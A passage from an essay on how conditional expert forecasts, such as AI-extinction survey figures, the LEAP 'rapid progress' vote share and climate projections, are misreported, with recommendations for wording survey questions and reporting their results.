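Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions didn't say how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it could do. This is a stronger criticism of the extinction questions, because respondents had to fill in those details themselves and we don't know what they imagined.

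Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts has since added that people often claimed nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove that claim. That seems right whether the true median is 3%, 5% or 10%, but it doesn't support using the 5% as a measurement of the risk.

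### The 23% chance of rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake in reporting results from its expert panel, LEAP. In 2025, the panel's members read the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the Institute announced that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

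A share of votes is not a probability. In Bouchard's example, an election forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure would both answer 30%.

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely. If it happens, she expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 16% to choose it, because people will disagree about what AI can do. The average share she expects is:

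0.1 × 86% + 0.9 × 16% = 23%

She could therefore answer 23% while thinking rapid progress is only 10% likely. A colleague who expects the same shares but thinks rapid progress is 40% likely might answer with the single most likely share, 16%. His answer would then be lower than hers even though he thinks rapid progress is more likely. The predicted share is sure to equal the probability of rapid progress only if the panel will be unanimous and correct and panellists report the average share they expect.

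On 14 November 2025, Bouchard noticed that the Institute was presenting vote shares as probabilities. Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, defended the practice, arguing that nobody can settle objectively which scenario came true. The researchers therefore let the panel's later verdict decide, so that they can reward accurate forecasts. Bouchard set out the problem with vote shares on 20 November. By 2 December the Institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Bouchard credits another forum user, titotal, with persuading the Institute.

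Murphy's argument is a good reason to ask for a metaprediction, but it doesn't justify treating a share as a probability. The Institute could have kept the incentive by asking how likely "rapid" was to be the panel's most common choice, as Karger and colleagues did in their survey of economists. Even that probability can differ from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose rapid progress is 10% likely, and the chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice is 90% if rapid progress happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance that "rapid" is the most common choice is then 13.5%.

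Correcting the report couldn't fix answers from panellists who had misunderstood the question. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and at least one panellist later said he had misread the question. If others gave the probability of rapid progress instead, the 23% averages answers to two different questions. The mistake affected only one of 18 questions, but that question covered AI progress most broadly.

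### Four ways to misread a conditional result

Take again the expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% with human-level AI by 2040 and 1% without it. A reader who sees these forecasts could go wrong in four ways:

| Mistake | What the reader concludes | What the expert thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the premise | The risk of catastrophe is 10% | It is 5.5% |
| Reading the premise as likely | She expects human-level AI by 2040 | It is as likely as not |
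| Reading the result as a causal effect | Delaying human-level AI past 2040 would cut the risk from 10% to 1% | She hasn't said |
| Swapping premise and outcome | If a catastrophe happens, there is a 10% chance that human-level AI existed by 2040 | There is a 91% chance (50 of 55 futures) |

The evidence that readers drop premises comes mainly from cases, such as Report 9 and the coverage of the 5% figure. McMahon and colleagues' interviews come closest to a test, since the interviewees overlooked scenarios that were in front of them. The card and die experiments show a related mistake under controlled conditions. People who give the joint probability remember the premise but count it as part of what has to happen.

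The history of RCP8.5 is the clearest case of people reading a premise as likely. There is also some experimental support. Baseball fans who imagined an Expos victory came to think it more probable, but they had written an explanation of the victory, which is far more than most readers do with a survey result.

Evidence on the causal mistake is thinner. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues found that the probability people gave an "if" sentence matched the conditional probability best when the premise made the outcome more likely, and worst when the two were unrelated. People seem to take "if" to mean that the premise is relevant to the outcome. But a premise can be relevant as a sign of something else, without causing the outcome. Oberauer and colleagues also found no such effect when they varied the connection between premise and outcome using only numbers.

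There is experimental evidence that people swap premise and outcome. López-Astorga and colleagues report that people often infer a conditional probability from its reverse alone. They describe a study by Khemlani and colleagues in which 43 people estimated, among other things, the chance of a large fall in terrorism if terrorists use a nuclear weapon, and then the chance of such an attack if terrorism falls sharply. Their answers to the reversed questions had almost no relation to the figures implied by their other answers.

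None of the press reports about the 5% made this swap, but it is an easy mistake to make with surveys like Clarke and colleagues', which ask about the causes of a hypothetical AI catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks that an AI catastrophe is 5% likely, that an AI-assisted war is 50% likely, and that if a catastrophe happens, there is a 20% chance it began with such a war. A careless reader could report that an AI-assisted war would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, when the researcher's figures imply a 2% chance.

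## How to write and report questions that rest on a premise

Journalists are responsible for some of these misreadings, but researchers can make them less likely by changing how they ask and report conditional questions. Several scientific bodies already have rules about stating assumptions, though following those rules would have prevented only some of the confusion.

### What existing standards require

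*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents a checklist for epidemic modellers called EPIFORGE 2020. A panel of 46 people helped develop it by rating the importance of each proposed item from 1 to 10. One of the 19 final items is to document the model's assumptions. During an epidemic, researchers must also state and justify any assumptions about current and future interventions.

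Report 9 largely did this, but many readers still dropped the premise from its figure of 510,000 deaths. EPIFORGE puts assumptions in the methods section, and its item on a summary for non-specialists covers the results and their uncertainty but not the assumptions. It has no item on how likely an assumption is. The checklist is mainly for forecasts of what will happen, and Pollett and colleagues say only that many of its principles may be useful for "what if" projections, where the assumptions matter even more.

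Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, require assessors at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to report their assumptions about any uncertainty they can't quantify alongside the numerical result. They warn that assessors who make no explicit assumption will make an implicit one, often that the uncertainty has no effect. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, extend this to press releases and news stories. They give the example of an assessment that assumes consumers fully follow some dietary advice and would change if they followed it only partly.

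That example includes no estimate of how likely consumers are to follow the advice. Benford and colleagues forbid assessors to comment on how likely or how large an unquantified uncertainty is. If assessors can say anything about it, they have to include it in the overall probability instead. This makes sense for a regulator that needs a single answer, but it would be a bad rule for a survey on AI risk, whose readers need the conditional forecast and the probability of the premise as well as the total.

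EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) offers less help with asking the questions. It tells researchers to think carefully about the order of questions and to document each expert's answers anonymously. But by its own account it contains "very limited discussion" of how to ask about two or more uncertain quantities, and a premise and its outcome are often two such quantities. Other guidelines may have the same gap. *Review of SEE guidelines*, which compares guidelines for structured expert elicitation, lists five under asking clear and well-defined questions but only two under conditional probabilities.

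The IPCC's guidance comes closest to having authors assess how likely a premise is. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, say that when one finding depends on another, authors should evaluate and report their certainty about each separately. They point out that a cause may be unlikely even when its effect would almost certainly follow. The rule doesn't clearly cover the most important premise in climate projections, the emissions scenario, because a scenario is an assumption rather than a finding. The guidance also puts "conditional assumptions" in the chapter text, where people who read only the summary won't see them. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, mentions criticism that authors applied the guidance inconsistently.

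### Experiments on wording and layout

The most relevant experiments on layout are about phrases such as "very likely", which the IPCC defines in a table as a probability of at least 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. One randomly assigned group had the table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in the sentences, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

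In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. Putting the numbers in the sentence raised the share of answers that matched the IPCC's definitions from 27% to 40%. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that some people's own beliefs may have influenced their answers even when they could see the numbers.

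*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with 924 people and sentences from American intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities that a phrase could mean, and the researchers measured how much this range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone answers 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the overlap is 10 points out of a combined span of 19, or 53%.

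| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that opened when the reader pointed at the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In the sentence | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link opened the table, and those who did typically opened it for only two of the eight sentences. Their average overlap was still only 44%.

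A premise in a methods section is much like a table behind a link, so these results are a good reason to put the premise in the same sentence as the number. But the evidence is only analogous, because a numerical range explains what a phrase means, while a premise limits which futures the number covers. Readers can also notice a premise and still misunderstand it, as many people did in the card experiments. Researchers could test the advice directly by showing randomly assigned groups the same forecast with its premise in the sentence, in a footnote or behind a link, then asking them whether the forecast gives the overall risk.

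Hart and colleagues also recommend frequencies, such as 10 in 1,000, when readers have to work out an unconditional probability from conditional ones. In experiments, people make this kind of calculation more reliably with frequencies, for example when working out the chance of disease after a positive test. The evidence is less clear when readers don't have to combine probabilities, and in one study people understood weather forecasts better as probabilities. A survey report could therefore give each forecast as a percentage and use a count of 1,000 possible futures to explain how the forecasts relate to each other. This is still an extrapolation, because the futures are imaginary, unlike patients whom a doctor can count.

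### Writing the questions

A survey on AI risk could ask the following:

1. How likely is it that HLMI will exist by the end of 2040?
2. Suppose that it does. How likely is it that AI causes human extinction by 2100?
3. Suppose that it doesn't. How likely is it that AI causes human extinction by 2100?
4. All things considered, how likely is it that AI causes human extinction by 2100?

The instructions would define HLMI and name a panel to decide in January 2041 whether it exists. Benford and colleagues require questions to be defined well enough that someone could, at least in principle, determine the true answer. A date and a way to decide whether the premise is true make respondents less likely to imagine different things, and let researchers find out later which conditional forecast applies. This advice rests on reasoning, and it has drawbacks. A date gives respondents a clue about how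 the technology arrived, and a premise that is easy to check, such as a score on a virology test, may not be the one that matters.

The reason to ask the first three questions is that together they give the overall risk (5.5% for someone who answers 50%, 10% and 1%). The questions take up respondents' time, especially if a survey has several premises. If the survey has to be shorter, it is better to drop question 4 than question 3. Either answer can be calculated from the other three, but small errors matter much more when calculating the answer to question 3. If the respondent above rounded her overall risk to 6%, her calculated risk without HLMI would double from 1% to 2%, and if she rounded her overall risk to 5%, the calculated risk would fall to zero.

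Questions 2 and 3 ask what respondents would expect if they learned whether HLMI existed. A researcher who wants to know the effect of building HLMI should say so in the question, as Williams and colleagues did for nuclear policies.

Randomising the order has more experimental support, although the experiments were on students and baseball fans, who thought an outcome was more likely after imagining it. If a random half of respondents answer question 4 first, the other questions can't influence their overall forecasts. Comparing their forecasts with the other half's shows how much answering the other questions first affects the overall forecast.

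This needs a large sample. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a survey needs about 250 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 people in each half, the shift would have to be about 18 points. With a small panel, it is probably better to ask everyone for the overall forecast first and accept that it may influence the conditional ones.

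Respondents should also be able to reject a premise, for example by ticking a box that says they can't imagine it coming true. Otherwise they may replace it with one they find more believable without saying so. This advice also rests on reasoning. But some people might use the box to avoid a hard question, and those who answer may not be typical of the whole group.

Suppose 30 of 100 experts reject HLMI by 2040 as impossible. The other 70 each give it a 50% chance and put the risk of extinction at 10% if it happens. The joint probability is 5% among those 70 but only 3.5% across the whole group, because it is zero for everyone who rejected the premise. Researchers should report how many people rejected the premise and include them in the group's joint and overall forecasts.

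Survey software can check answers for contradictions immediately and show them to the respondent. Someone might give HLMI a 50% chance and put the risk at 10% with HLMI and 1% without it, but put the overall risk at 12%. Changing her probability for HLMI can't fix this, because 12% is higher than both of her conditional forecasts. She could lower the overall risk to 5.5% or raise the risk with HLMI to 23%. The software should let her change any answer without recommending one.

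The evidence for returning contradictory answers to respondents is modest. When Karger and colleagues did this and excluded the contradictions that remained, some forecasts changed slightly, but nobody knows yet whether they became more accurate. Respondents may also change whichever answer is easiest to change, so researchers should publish both the original and revised answers. EFSA recommends a similar check when researchers fit a curve to a few of an expert's answers, because the curve implies many judgments the expert was never asked to make.

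### Reporting the answers

The premise should appear in the same sentence as the number, and the layout experiments indirectly support this. It should also be in plain words, because a newcomer won't know what "the rapid scenario" or "A1B" refers to. Stating the premise this way makes sentences longer, and an editor may still cut it.

The report should give the probability of the premise and the unconditional forecast next to the conditional one. A reader who sees all three is less likely to treat the premise as a prediction. The climate scenario RCP8.5 was published without a probability, and some readers took it for a prediction, although we can't be sure that a probability would have prevented this. If the researchers didn't ask how likely the premise was, they should say so. They can sometimes borrow an estimate from another panel, but they should name that panel, since its members may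 have understood the premise differently.

Researchers should combine each person's answers before averaging across the group. The reason is arithmetic, as in the earlier example with three experts. This requires the same people to answer every question, so it can't be done in surveys that give different questions to different groups. The published medians may also look inconsistent with one another, which a short note can explain.

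Causal verbs such as "raises", "cuts" and "leads to" are appropriate only when the researchers asked about an intervention. "An invasion of Taiwan would double the risk of nuclear catastrophe" sounds causal. A more careful version is "Nuclear experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2045 at about 10% if China invades Taiwan by 2030, compared with 5% overall". This advice is based on reasoning, and some readers will infer a cause from "if" anyway.

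The advice to give both percentages instead of saying "double" has better support. Hart and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to misinterpret relative changes in risk, such as being told that a treatment "halves" a risk when it reduces it from 8% to 4%. They advise against giving the relative change even alongside the absolute one, because it still influences people's preferences.

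Finally, the report should record whether the premise has come true. The experts' 0.3% forecast for a human-caused epidemic became misleading when AI passed the virology test soon after the survey. A dated note on the survey's web page could have warned readers, though someone has to keep such notes up to date. Pollett and colleagues recommend time-stamped versions of published forecast data, which also show what forecasters could have known. The note shouldn't simply replace the old unconditional forecast with the conditional one, because other things will have changed since the survey.

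### Three sentences rewritten

The faulty sentences below are invented, but they resemble the misreadings described earlier. The corrected ones use figures from the AI Impacts survey, Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, and Bamber and colleagues' study of ice sheets.

| Faulty | Corrected |
|---|---|
| AI researchers say there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. | Assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. The median was also 5% for a question without this assumption, about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. |
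| AI will raise American economic growth to 3.3% a year, economists predict. | If AI can outperform every freelance software engineer, shorten years of research to months or days and run robots that do chores in any home by the end of 2030, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.3% a year from 2025 to 2030. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, and their median growth forecast was 2.5% all things considered. |
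| Melting ice will raise the sea by 2 metres by 2100, experts warn. | If the planet is 5 °C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation, there is more than a 5% chance that the sea will have risen by over 2 metres, according to a 2019 study that used experts' judgments about ice sheets. The experts did not estimate how likely 5 °C was, but its chance is below 5% even in the highest of the new emissions scenarios published in 2026. |

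The corrected sentence about extinction still leaves out how likely its premise is. Adding the survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 would repeat the original mistake, because that forecast also rests on a premise.

The sentence about growth comes closest to following all the rules, because Karger and colleagues asked for all three figures. A reader might still subtract 2.5% from 3.3% and treat the difference as the effect of rapid AI progress. The scenario describes the end of 2030, so it is too early to say whether it has come true.

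The sentence about sea level has no unconditional forecast, because the experts judged only two temperatures, which don't form a partition.

All three corrected versions are several times as long as the faulty ones, which makes them hard to fit in a headline. When there is room for only one number, the unconditional forecast is usually safer because it has no added premise for a reader to forget. A headline about the economists' survey could say "Economists expect American growth of 2.5% a year to 2030". The sea-level study has no unconditional forecast, so its headline has to keep the "if", as in "Sea could rise over 2 metres by 2100 if planet warms by 5 °C".
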